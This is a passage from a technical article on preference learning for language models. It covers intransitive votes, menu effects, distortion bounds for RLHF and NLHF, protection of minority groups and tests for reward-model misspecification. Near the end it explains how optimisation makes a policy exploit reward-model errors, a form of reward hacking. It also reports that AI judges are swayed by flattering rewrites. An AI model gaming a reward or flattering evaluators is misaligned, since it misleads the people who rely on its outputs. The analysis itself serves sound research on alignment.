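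A different link function would not remove the effect, because unrelated models with similar score gaps don't show it. A likely reason is that near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. If each voter forms a noisy impression of both answers, the noise that the two impressions share cancels out. A factor of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between the impressions, assuming impressions of unrelated models are uncorrelated. The effect fits poorly with the simplest version of Xing's account, in which pairs that are hard to tell apart should produce less decisive votes.

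Correcting for the violation left the leaderboard order almost unchanged, and no two related models swapped places. Preference models that had to learn from the votes alone which pairs needed correcting, including a version of the General Preference Model, improved predictions of new votes by about 0.02% at most, and did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairs they hadn't seen. A six-parameter correction based on which models are related improved predictions by about 0.1%, mostly by predicting ties better. The single-score assumption is measurably wrong here, but a more flexible preference model doesn't do noticeably better.

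Arena votes may also be less consistent than votes cast in ordinary use. *Inclusion Arena* (2025) collects comparisons inside real applications, and its data showed fewer signs of cycles than Arena's when the researchers fitted the same model to both.

### Cycles in model judges

Language models now supply many preference labels, and researchers can easily have them compare every pair of answers. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, measured cycles in language models' judgments of long answers to questions. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, looked for cases in UltraFeedback where a judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C.

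| Judge | Source | Inconsistent cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Jahan and colleagues | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 | Jahan and colleagues | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Jahan and colleagues | 15.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | Tripathi and colleagues | 7.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Tripathi and colleagues | 10.8% |

Inconsistency rates from different studies aren't directly comparable. *TrustJudge* (2025), for example, also counts a case as inconsistent when a judge calls A and B equal, and B and C equal, but not A and C. These rates also don't rule out a single score, since one ordering with noise could produce any of them. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites a finding that inconsistencies are more common between items of similar quality, which noise would also cause.

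In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) separated noise from structure by asking seven open-weight models the same questions many times, varying the wording, the order of the options and their labels. The models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which city is larger, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on such dilemmas.

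They measured how far the choices fell short of strong transitivity and compared this with the shortfall expected from a single noisy ordering, without assuming a particular link function. In nearly every case, the shortfall was larger than noise could explain. It remained significant for every model and task when they held the wording and order fixed. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

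Their alternative treats a model's choices as a mixture of consistent orderings:

P(i ≻ j) = Σ πₖ · [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · σ(θₖ(i) − θₖ(j)) ]

Here πₖ is the weight of ordering k, θₖ contains its scores, and αₖ is the chance of a purely random answer. In most cases, the mixture with at most five orderings predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

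Different orderings can come from confusion about a fact rather than from different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one. The split in human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas is easier to interpret. An ordering that protects children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of comparisons, and one that protects people of high status accounted for 26%.

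The mixture also leaves some violations unexplained. It needed only one ordering to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in three of the four tasks, yet the choices in those tasks still violated strong transitivity. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orderings from noise shared by similar items, and such noise is a leading explanation for the Arena results.

If a judge does switch between orderings, labeling data with it has the same effect as pooling labels from several groups of people. A developer couldn't separate the labels by ordering by recording who made each pick, because every label would come from the same judge.

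### When other options change the choice

Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. The standard counterexample is a commuter who is equally likely to drive or take a blue bus. A red bus, identical except for its colour, then starts running on the same route. Under independence, the odds between the car and the blue bus stay even, so if the two buses are equally popular, the commuter would choose each option a third of the time. But the commuter would probably still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses.

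The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to a set S of responses implies independence directly:

P(y | x, S) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, z)), summed over all z in S

Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B cancels the sum and leaves exp(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), whatever else S contains.

Pooling annotators' choices can be enough to break this rule. In the running example, 60% of annotators choose A and 40% choose C when those are the only options. When B is added, the 40% switch from C to B without anyone changing their mind about A and C, so the odds of A against C go from 1.5 to infinite.

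In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued that reward models that assume independence can give a language model an incentive to produce responses people don't prefer. The results can be especially bad when developers change the format of the question, for example by asking annotators to choose among more than two responses. The near-duplicate responses discussed earlier are an example of the red-bus problem.

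Bakshi and colleagues looked for the effect in language-model judges. Eight models answered 200 prompts, and four judges chose between two or three answers at a time. They compared sets of answers from two related models and an outsider with sets in which an unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of the relatives. When both relatives were present, the log-odds of a judge choosing the outsider over the relative that was not replaced were 0.10 higher, which is an increase of about 10% in the odds. If three equally good options behaved exactly like the car and the buses, the increase in log-odds would be 0.69.

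Much of this small shift may come from pooling prompts, since related models tend to do well on the same prompts. Within single prompts, the average shift was 0.03, which was not clearly different from zero, although two of the four judges showed a clear effect of 0.12.

Tripathi and colleagues measured how often Llama 3 judges reversed their ranking of two responses when a third response shown with them was replaced. The ranking reversed in 7.1% of cases for the 70B model and 10.5% for the 8B model when the replaced response came last, and in 13.5% and 17.0% when it came first. Some reversals would happen by chance even if nothing changed, so these rates are best read as upper limits on the effect of the third response.

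A general preference model still assumes that the preference between two responses doesn't depend on which other responses the annotator saw, because it compares only two at a time. This matters when annotators rank four responses together and the developer splits the ranking into six pairs. To represent the influence of the other responses, a model would need the whole set as input.

Placing two responses side by side can change how a judge evaluates them. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the losing response in a pair to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. The judges' pairwise verdicts flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% when they scored each response separately. A general preference model trained on the pairwise verdicts would also learn this sensitivity to style.

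### Context that the reward model never sees

Some apparent inconsistency disappears when the reward model receives more information. For example, Zhang and colleagues created the cycles in their test data by changing the criterion from pair to pair. A might be preferred to B for honesty, B to C for helpfulness, and C to A for honesty. The honesty judgments alone give the consistent order C, A, B. A reward model that received the criterion as input could fit all of these preferences with one score per response for each criterion.

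Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, in which a model first determines which context applies, such as the user's purpose, and then judges the responses in that context. They built data in which changing the stated context reverses the preferred response. Existing models benefited from the added context but didn't fully account for it. A reward model trained on such data outperformed the GPT-4 of the time on these judgments.

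*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) fits a mixture of Bradley-Terry models to ordinary preference choices without labelled contexts. It then uses the context of a request to weight each model.

Choosing the right context is a separate problem from judging well within it. Suppose the 60% and 40% in the running example represent two possible purposes behind the same prompt instead of two groups of people. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for first, second and third choices, A is the better answer only if the system is more than two thirds sure of the first purpose. Below that, B is better, because wrongly choosing A gives the user their last choice. A compromise like B can therefore be sensible when the purpose is uncertain, even though it looks like a defect when the purpose is known.

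There is little evidence so far that supplying context removes most violations. When Tripathi and colleagues had judges assess instruction following instead of overall quality, the share of intransitive cases fell by about a fifth, from 10.8% to 8.5% for Llama 3 8B and from 7.6% to 6.0% for the 70B model. Bakshi and colleagues gave each language model a separate score for each of 20 prompt topics, but votes between related models were still more one-sided than the scores implied. However, topics only roughly capture what users want, and a single criterion can still be interpreted in different ways.

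### How much is known about people judging responses

The evidence is thin for the case that matters most in training, where many people compare several responses to the same prompt. Bakshi and colleagues found that human choices between summaries written by the same policy were 1.17 times as decisive as the scores implied, but the effect wasn't clear in the training portion of the data alone. In PRISM, where 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen, they found a clear red-bus pattern for only one pair of related models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

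Violations of the single-score form are therefore well documented in human votes between language models and in repeated choices by language models themselves. In the human votes, the violations are modest and hardly affect the models' ranking. Menu effects also appear in model judges, though the best-controlled estimate is small. Human majorities may often form cycles over responses to one prompt, and individual annotators may hold stable cyclic preferences about them, but neither has been shown. Liu and colleagues' theorems on the likelihood of cycles don't show either, because they depend on assumed distributions of rankings.

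A direct test would be expensive but feasible. By the calculation for Toyoda's test, confirming weak transitivity for three responses to one prompt would take roughly 1,260 picks if the closest majority were 55%. A developer would have to repeat this over many prompts to learn how common cycles are. If some annotators compared all three pairs, and did so again later, the developer could also tell whether any cycle came from individual annotators or from pooling their answers.

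## Which structure protects minority judgments?

People mean at least four things by "protecting" a minority's judgments. A developer might count the minority's gains and losses in full when choosing the response that does the most good on average. They might make the worst-off group as well off as possible, or give each group influence in proportion to its size, so that 40% of annotators determine about 40% of the answers. Or they might show anyone who uses the reward model or the chatbot that people disagree. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) draws similar distinctions, treating utilitarian, strategyproof, harm-bounded and public-spirit alignment as different optimisation problems over one set, which it calls the impact space.

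These aims conflict in the running example. The table assumes that each group's first, second and third choices score 2, 1 and 0, and that training does not penalize moving away from the reference policy.

| Method | What the policy produces | Majority's average score (60%) | Minority's average score (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry fit to all picks | always B | 1 | 2 |
| Majority vote on each pair, then a Bradley-Terry fit | always A | 2 | 0 |
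| NLHF | always A | 2 | 0 |
| Free win probabilities | A or B, depending on the summary | 2 or 1 | 0 or 2 |
| One reward model per group, highest average | always B | 1 | 2 |
| One reward model per group, maximin | A 1/3, B 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Proportional influence | A 60%, B 40% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| One policy per group | A for the majority, B for the minority | 2 | 2 |

The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit looks surprisingly good for the minority here, but only because the minority's favourite is the majority's second choice. If the majority ranked the responses A, C, B instead, the same fit would put A first, which is the minority's last choice. Pooled scores favour responses that few people rank near the bottom, whether or not a minority prefers them.

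### How much average benefit a method can lose

Average benefit has the most developed theory. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, keep the Bradley-Terry model for each person but let every person have different scores. Each user has a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 for each response y, and picks y over y′ with probability

σ(β · (u(y) − u(y′)))

β measures how strongly users' choices depend on utility. At β = 5, a user picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 about 99.3% of the time, but picks a response that is better by only 0.1 about 62% of the time.

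A method's distortion is the worst case, over all populations, of

highest achievable average utility / average utility of the method's policy

given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means that the method always finds the best policy.

The two cases in the previous section show why this ratio is hard to keep low. The picks were the same in both, but the average utilities of A and B were 0.60 and 0.94 in the first case and 0.60 and 0.18 in the second. Always choosing B gives a ratio of 1 in the first case and 3.33 in the second, while always choosing A gives 1.57 and 1. A policy that produced A about 66% of the time and B otherwise would have a ratio of 1.31 in both cases, so mixing hedges against not knowing the utilities behind the picks.

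Gölz and colleagues' bounds come from one inequality, which they call the linearisation lemma. Write U(y) for the average utility of y across users. Then

P(y ≻ y′) − ½ ≤ β · (L · U(y) − ℓ · U(y′))

where L = ¼ is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½) / β is the slope of the straight line from the curve's midpoint to its value at β. At β = 5, ℓ is about 0.099.

The proof starts with a single user. If the user prefers y, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, so the user's probability of picking y exceeds ½ by at most βL(u(y) − u(y′)). If the user prefers y′, the curve lies below the straight line, so the bound is βℓ(u(y) − u(y′)). Since ℓ is smaller than L, both bounds are at most β(L·u(y) − ℓ·u(y′)). That expression is linear in the utilities, so averaging it over users gives the lemma.

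The bound for NLHF follows in one step. Its policy wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, and one of those rivals is the policy π* with the highest average utility. The left side of the lemma is therefore at least zero when NLHF's policy meets π*, which means L · U(NLHF) ≥ ℓ · U(π*). So the distortion is at most

L / ℓ = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 2.53 at β = 5. Gölz and colleagues suggest a slightly lower β of 4.6, which gives about 2.34. At that β, users pick the worst possible response over the best in 1% of comparisons.

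No method can guarantee less than L/ℓ if each user supplies only one comparison. The proof uses a population in which a minority strongly prefers one response. At β = 5, suppose 19.9% of users give that response a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the rest give it 0 and every other response 0.1. The minority chooses its preferred response much more consistently than the majority chooses against it, so every pair splits exactly 50 to 50. The minority's preferred response has an average utility of 0.199, and each of the others has 0.080, a ratio of 2.48. The ratio moves towards 2.53 as the majority's utility of 0.1 is reduced and the group sizes are adjusted to match.

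Because every pair splits evenly, it is impossible to tell from the picks which response is special. With many responses, a method can find it only by luck. This is the clearest example of a minority that loses because information is missing, and changing the model's form would not help. When users each supply several comparisons, an unusual method might detect the minority from patterns within each person's picks. But the same bound still applies to every method that gives a response no more than an equal share of the probability if it loses to all the others by majority vote, including NLHF and ordinary RLHF.

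Single-score training has weaker guarantees:

| Method | Distortion at β = 5, no limit on distance from the reference policy | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least 2.53 | at least 2.53 |
| NLHF | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Single-score RLHF | between 3.48 and 6.42 | can grow exponentially with β |

Without a limit, RLHF produces the response with the highest Borda score. The upper bound on its distortion is (L/ℓ)² because the proof has to apply the lemma twice, and the lower bound comes from a specific population. For large β, the lower bound grows roughly as β and the upper bound as β²/4. Direct preference optimization has the same distortion as RLHF in this setting.

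### When RLHF picks a tiny minority's favourite

The exponential result comes from a case with three responses, D, E and F. The minority is a share δ = 10 / (10 + e^β) of users, which is 6.3% at β = 5 and 0.045% at β = 10.

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority's utility | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority's utility | 1/β | 0 | 1 |

F is the best response by far. Suppose F dominates the comparisons, but the reference policy almost never produces it and produces D and E about half the time each. If training must stay close to the reference policy, it can shift probability freely between D and E but can hardly raise F's, so the choice that matters is between D and E. At β = 5, D is better, with an average utility of 0.187 compared with 0.063 for E, and users prefer D to E 69% of the time.

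RLHF still chooses E. Almost all the data about D and E come from comparisons with F, which E wins 6.9% of the time and D only 4.8%. E's wins come from the minority, who nearly always choose it over F. D wins less often because the minority is indifferent between D and F, and the majority likes D only slightly more than E. If F appears more than about 18 times as often as each of the others, this difference outweighs D's direct win over E, and E gets the higher score.

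The ratio of the two average utilities is e^β / (10β), which is 3.0 at β = 5 and 220 at β = 10. NLHF avoids the error because it uses the win probability for D and E directly, however rarely annotators compared them. If the developer draws the two members of each pair together instead of independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, whatever the value of β.

The construction needs a large mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those that the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues examine this mismatch in more detail for RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the scores can be. They call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential bound is therefore best read as a warning about collecting comparisons on text unlike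 the model's own, which developers can avoid doing.

None of these results guarantees a minority anything. In the exponential example, the failure is that the minority gets its favourite. Conversely, suppose 60% of users value only one response and 40% value only another, each at 1. NLHF always produces the first, which is the best policy on average, so the ratio is 1, the best possible, even though 40% of users get nothing. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient, and leave the extension to fairness as an open question.

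### Guarantees for named groups

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the NLHF guarantee from the whole population to every group on a list. They start from the fact that a chatbot with user accounts often has information about the user, such as their settings or past conversations, and can give different people different answers.

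If the groups don't overlap, a developer can run NLHF once for each. Overlapping groups are harder, because a 70-year-old nurse belongs to both "nurses" and "over-65s" but receives only one answer. Running it separately for each combination of groups could create 2^K problems for K groups and leave very little data for each.

Their algorithm keeps one response distribution and one weight for each group. When a user arrives, it blends the distributions of the user's groups, records one comparison, and updates those groups. With enough data, no fixed policy beats the blended one by more than a small margin among the members of any listed group. The lemma then gives each group the same bound of L/ℓ, measured against the best single policy for that group. The number of users needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share,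 so a smallest group of 1% requires about ten times as many users in total as one of 10%.

The guarantee is much stronger for a group whose members agree. If they share a favourite that the policy is allowed to produce, the group's distortion approaches 1. In the running example, the algorithm would learn to give A to the first group and B to the second.

Brodkey and colleagues tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, grouped into six overlapping groups by traits such as age and expertise. They simulated one comparison per person and calculated distortion from held-out ratings. The table gives the average distortion for whichever group did worst.

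| Policy | Coffee ratings | Answers to a science question |
|---|---|---|
| Group-based method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method, whole population only | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

On the coffee data, a policy that hadn't learned anything served the worst-off group better than NLHF did. Training on the whole population raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups. The second test is weaker evidence about people, because Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied the ratings while playing sixteen personas. The researchers also chose the coffee groups partly by searching a reserved portion of the ratings for groups with unusual tastes, so these results probably show the method in favourable conditions.

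The protection covers only groups that the developer has listed and whose members it can identify when they use the model. A member who disagrees with the rest of a listed group is in the same position as a minority in the whole population.

### What reward models do with divided labels

The theory assumes that a method learns the right win probabilities, but a fitted reward model might miss disagreement among annotators altogether. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Diverging Preferences*, using two datasets that kept every annotator's label. Annotators disagreed about which response was better, and their preferences were more than slight, in 39% of the roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2.

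The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why people had disagreed. Differences over length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24%. Carelessness therefore did not cause most of the disagreement, but much of it was about matters such as headings and word counts, where overruling a minority does little harm.

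The researchers trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B, a small model by current standards, and tested them on 500 new pairs of responses from each dataset. One type of reward model predicted the helpfulness scores, from 1 to 5, that annotators had given. After training on combined scores, it treated pairs that strongly divided annotators much more like pairs they agreed on than like ties. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 when annotators had agreed on the better one, 1.34 when some strongly preferred one response and some strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 when most had called the pair a tie.

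Bradley-Terry models had the same problem. Training them on every label instead of the majority's lowered their average probability for the preferred response on agreed MultiPref pairs from 0.79 to 0.67, but they still didn't separate divided pairs from agreed ones. This is a failure to generalise, since the Bradley-Terry form can represent an even split on a single pair by giving both responses the same score. Reward models that predicted a distribution of scores were better at recognising divided pairs, raising the AUROC (the chance of correctly telling a random divided pair from a random agreed one) by 0.16.

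*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies hate speech, a subject where disagreement matters more. In HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 online posts, three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. They disagreed on nearly half of the posts. For 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive.

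They trained three classifiers based on BERT, an older language model. The first learned the majority label. The second learned the share of annotators who chose each label, so a two-to-one split became 67% and 33%. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs to make a prediction. Accuracy in the table means agreement with the majority label.

| | Majority label | Proportions | Separate annotators |
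|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when annotators agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy when they disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Prediction matched a minority label on disputed posts | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Average confidence when wrong on hateful-or-offensive disputes | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

The drop in accuracy is weaker evidence of lost minority views than the paper's title implies. Disputed posts are closer calls, and another three annotators might have reversed many of the two-to-one votes. The predictions also matched a minority label about 30% of the time, close to the one-third of labels that outvoted annotators supplied. The difference in confidence is more worrying, because the classifier trained on majority labels was wrong with 71% confidence on the posts where people disagreed, so a moderator would have had little warning of its errors.

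Muhumuza and colleagues also checked whether annotators had misread the posts. Annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels, and in 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, more than half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. They apparently saw the same evidence but applied different thresholds. The researchers conclude that the remedy is better annotation, such as a graded scale of harm. They tested no reward models and present the extension to RLHF as a hypothesis.

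*Hidden Consensus* examines how picking one winner can discard responses that most people accept. Twenty Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three participants judged the three responses to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more participants, so choosing only the top response would discard another that a majority had accepted. The response in one of the three positions came top for only 14 prompts but had majority approval for 73.

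The 79% mainly reflects how readily participants accepted responses, and doesn't show that different responses appealed to different groups. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each acceptance were an independent draw at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have at least two responses with majority approval. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that different responses appealed to different groups. For example, some participants accepted an answer about the use of Malay in private companies because it explained the conflict between national identity and workplace habits, while the top answer gave only practical advice.

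The study did not train a reward model, and a model that assigns each response a single score could represent its main finding by scoring several acceptable responses nearly equally. Minority judgments are lost when researchers ask people to pick one winner, or train a policy to produce only the highest-scoring response.

### Giving each group its share

If each group's influence were proportional to its size, a group with a small lead would not control every response. A rule called random dictatorship achieves this exactly by drawing a person at random and producing that person's favourite response. Over many requests, a response that 40% of people like best appears 40% of the time.

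Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, show that pairwise picks aren't enough to implement this rule in general. A population split equally between the rankings A > B > C and C > B > A has the same win probabilities as one in which all six rankings are equally common. But under the rule, B should never appear for the first population and should appear a third of the time for the second.

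Their alternative uses an upper limit that the picks do provide. People who like response y best choose it in every comparison, so their share of the population can't exceed y's lowest win probability:

u(y) = the smallest value of P(y ≻ z) over all rivals z

The policy then produces each response in proportion to this limit:

π(y) = u(y) / (sum of u over all responses)

In the running example, A's lowest win probability is 0.6, B's is 0.4 and C's is 0. The policy produces A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, which matches the sizes of the groups. In the evenly split population with two opposite rankings, every response's lowest win probability is 0.5, so each appears a third of the time. Supporters of A and C then get two thirds of their proportional share, and B appears although nobody ranks it first. In general, each response receives at least its share of first choices divided by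 the sum of the lowest win probabilities. A developer can calculate that sum from the picks and so knows how far off the policy could be.

The rule also limits what a group gains by misreporting. A group with share w can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2, whatever it reports. Under a Bradley-Terry fit, the 60% group in the running example benefits from pretending to like B least. Under this rule, the same pretence would raise C's limit to 0.4 and lower A's probability from 60% to 43%.

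Giving groups proportional influence means giving up some majority support. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee every group a positive fraction of its share and always choose a Condorcet winner. Their compromise multiplies each u(y) by exp(k · u(y)), where the developer chooses k. With k = 10, the running example's policy would produce A about 92% of the time.

An experiment tested the proportional rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. It compared each film's probability under the policy with the film's share of first choices. The lowest ratio of probability to share was 0.49 for the proportional rule and 0 for both RLHF and NLHF, which gave some people's favourite films no probability. But the proportional rule's choices won only 60% of comparisons with a randomly chosen film, compared with about 78% for RLHF and 77% for NLHF.

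The benefit was smaller when the researchers fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5 3B, on ordinary instructions, using GPT-4.1 to pick the preferred responses. The lowest ratio was 0.50, compared with 0.38 for direct preference optimization, when the groups differed in preferred style, and 0.14 compared with 0.13 when they differed in expertise. The researchers caution that measuring these ratios for a language model is an unsolved problem, because another model has to be used to classify which group each response suits.

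A proportional policy is fair over many requests, but each user sees only one answer. A member of the minority in the running example would still get their last choice 60% of the time, with no sign in the answer that another view exists. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that pluralism requires the disagreement to stay visible in the response itself. An answer that sets out both positions might do this better than one that gives a single position chosen at random. Any of the reward models could in principle learn to favour such an answer, provided annotators see some and like them.

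Developers can also preserve disagreement among annotators before training the policy. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira (2025) propose using several reward models, so that the share of models that score one response above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. In the running example, 60% of the models would rank the responses A, B, C and 40% would rank them B, C, A. The developer still has to decide what the policy should do about the disagreement.

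### When a minority should not get its way

A method that gives more weight to a minority's strong preferences will do so whatever those preferences are. In the Pell Grant example, that helped the students who needed the money. But suppose 5% of users would each gain 20 units of utility from an answer that mocks an ethnic group, and the other 95% would each lose 1. The answer would raise average utility by 0.05, so a policy that maximises average utility would give it.

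Gölz and colleagues' model limits this danger by keeping everyone's utility between 0 and 1. A minority of 5% can then outweigh the rest only if it cares more than 19 times as much per person. A small, fervent group can still prevail over a large, indifferent one, and that group has a reason to exaggerate if a developer asks people how strongly they feel.

The other forms of protection have similar problems. The maximin rule would give a group of 1% as much say as a group of 40%, whatever the smaller group wanted. Under proportional influence, if 10% of annotators held a false medical belief, 10% of the answers would reflect it, and users who didn't share the belief would sometimes get dangerous advice.

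Annotators' picks don't show whether a minority needs protection or others need protection from it. When annotators split two to one over whether a post is hateful, the label counts are the same whether the outvoted annotator belongs to the group under attack or shares the attacker's contempt. Muhumuza and colleagues therefore recommend recruiting annotators from the communities that a post targets, which requires a judgment about whose view should count for more. They also point out that this work exposes those annotators to abuse and calls for fair pay, informed consent and mental-health support.

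*Position* (2026) argues for a non-negotiable floor that comes before any attempt to represent preferences, and accepts that it would rule out many preferences people hold. The floor would block the mocking answer and the dangerous advice under every reward model in the table. It would also overrule some sincere minority judgments, including religious or political judgments that most annotators find offensive, so developers who adopt it have to justify where they set it on grounds other than the comparisons.

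## When the model's form, rather than the data, causes the failure

When a trained model favours the wrong response, the developer may have collected too few comparisons, fitted them with a reward model of the wrong form, or asked questions whose answers could not show which response was better. All three faults make the reward model rank some responses badly, but they need different remedies, and the developer can test for each.

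| Cause | Test | Sign of this cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few data | Refit on larger samples of the same kind | The error keeps shrinking | More comparisons, or a model that shares more across responses |
| Wrong form | Refit with the same pairs in different proportions | The error stops shrinking, and the scores depend on the proportions | A form that can fit the win probabilities, or more weight on the pairs that matter |
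| Missing information | Look for two populations that would make the same picks but need different responses | Every form gives both populations the same answer | A new kind of data, such as repeated labels, annotators' identities or strength of preference |

The two earlier sets of utilities that produce the same picks are an example of missing information.

Disagreement between reward models trained on the same comparisons is an easily checked sign of too little data. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) measured this on 37,614 new comparisons labelled by a synthetic judge. The models' average verdict was wrong on 24% of all the comparisons, but on 41% of the tenth where the models disagreed most. Disagreement may not reveal a wrong form, because models that share a wrong assumption can agree on the same wrong answer. In the running example, every Bradley-Terry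 model would put B above A if it had plenty of comparisons spread equally over the pairs.

Adding more of the same data can also help only very slowly. Pukdee and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call connectivity. Any two scoring functions in the reward class differ by some amount on the pairs annotators judged and by some amount on the responses the model will later have to rank. Connectivity is the lowest ratio of the first difference to the second. When it is low, two reward models can nearly agree on all the training comparisons and still disagree about the later responses.

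Researchers trained the same simple reward model separately on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested it on prompts from UltraFeedback. Accuracy was 74.0% with Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, 74.8% with PKU-SafeRLHF, 78.4% with SHP and 82.2% with UltraFeedback. The first two datasets mostly contain safety comparisons, and their connectivity was about 5 and 18 times lower than SHP's. The model's form and the number of comparisons were the same throughout, so the eight-point range comes from differences in the comparisons each dataset contains. An existing reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

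### Changing how often each pair appears

As shown earlier, fitting finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true win probabilities, weighting each pair by how often annotators compared it. The test for a wrong form relies on this result. In the running example, B scores about 0.31 above A when annotators compare all pairs equally often. If they compare A and B ten times as often as the other pairs, the scores of A, B and C become about 0, −0.31 and −1.55, and A comes first.

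| Pair | True win probability | Fit with equal proportions | Fit with ten times as many A–B comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The order changes when A–B comparisons become more than twice as common as each of the others. At exactly twice, A and B tie.

If the model's form were correct, the fitted scores would not change with each pair's share of the data. For example, if annotators preferred A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% and A to C 77.8%, scores of 0 for A, −0.41 for B and −1.25 for C would fit all three pairs exactly.

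The developer can run this test on existing data by multiplying the loss on every A–B comparison by ten and fitting again. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the gap between A's and B's scores would shift by about 0.62, more than eight times the standard error of the shift. The weights must depend only on which pair is being compared, because weighting by which response won would distort the win rates. The same mix of annotators must also judge every pair. If the majority group supplied most of the A–B labels, for example, a change in the scores could come from who judged each pair.

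A shift in the scores shows that something in the assumed family is wrong. The reward class might be too small, or it might be impossible to fit the preferences with a single score per response. To find out which, the developer can give every response its own free score and repeat the test. If the scores stop shifting, the reward class was too small. In the running example, the scores are already free and no link function fits, so the problem is using one score for the whole population.

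This test needs pairs that form a closed loop, as do the goodness-of-fit tests used on sports results, but typical preference datasets lack such pairs. A developer with ordinary data can still vary the mix of prompt types, but any resulting shift could come from parameters the prompts share. Passing the test also doesn't show that annotators are interchangeable.

### How optimisation magnifies an error

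Training with a penalty weight λ of 0.1 multiplies the odds of B against A by about 21, even though the reward gap is only 0.31. If the reference policy produces the three responses equally often, the trained policy produces B about 95% of the time before the reweighting and A about 96% of the time after it. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, and the two reward models predict their picks about equally well, with average errors of 0.18 and 0.16. A developer who compared the models only on prediction would have little reason to expect opposite behaviour from the trained policies.

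*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows that the exponential in the trained policy's formula can amplify a reward that does not match true quality.

The exponential magnifies random errors too. Suppose many responses are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The trained policy favours the overrated ones, and the responses it produces are overrated on average by

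s² / λ

With s = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the average overestimate is 0.1. Lowering λ to 0.02 raises it to 0.5. If the reward model's errors come from having too little data, collecting four times as many comparisons halves s and cuts the overestimate to a quarter. Errors caused by the wrong form don't shrink this way, so the policy keeps exploiting them.

### Two-stage and direct training

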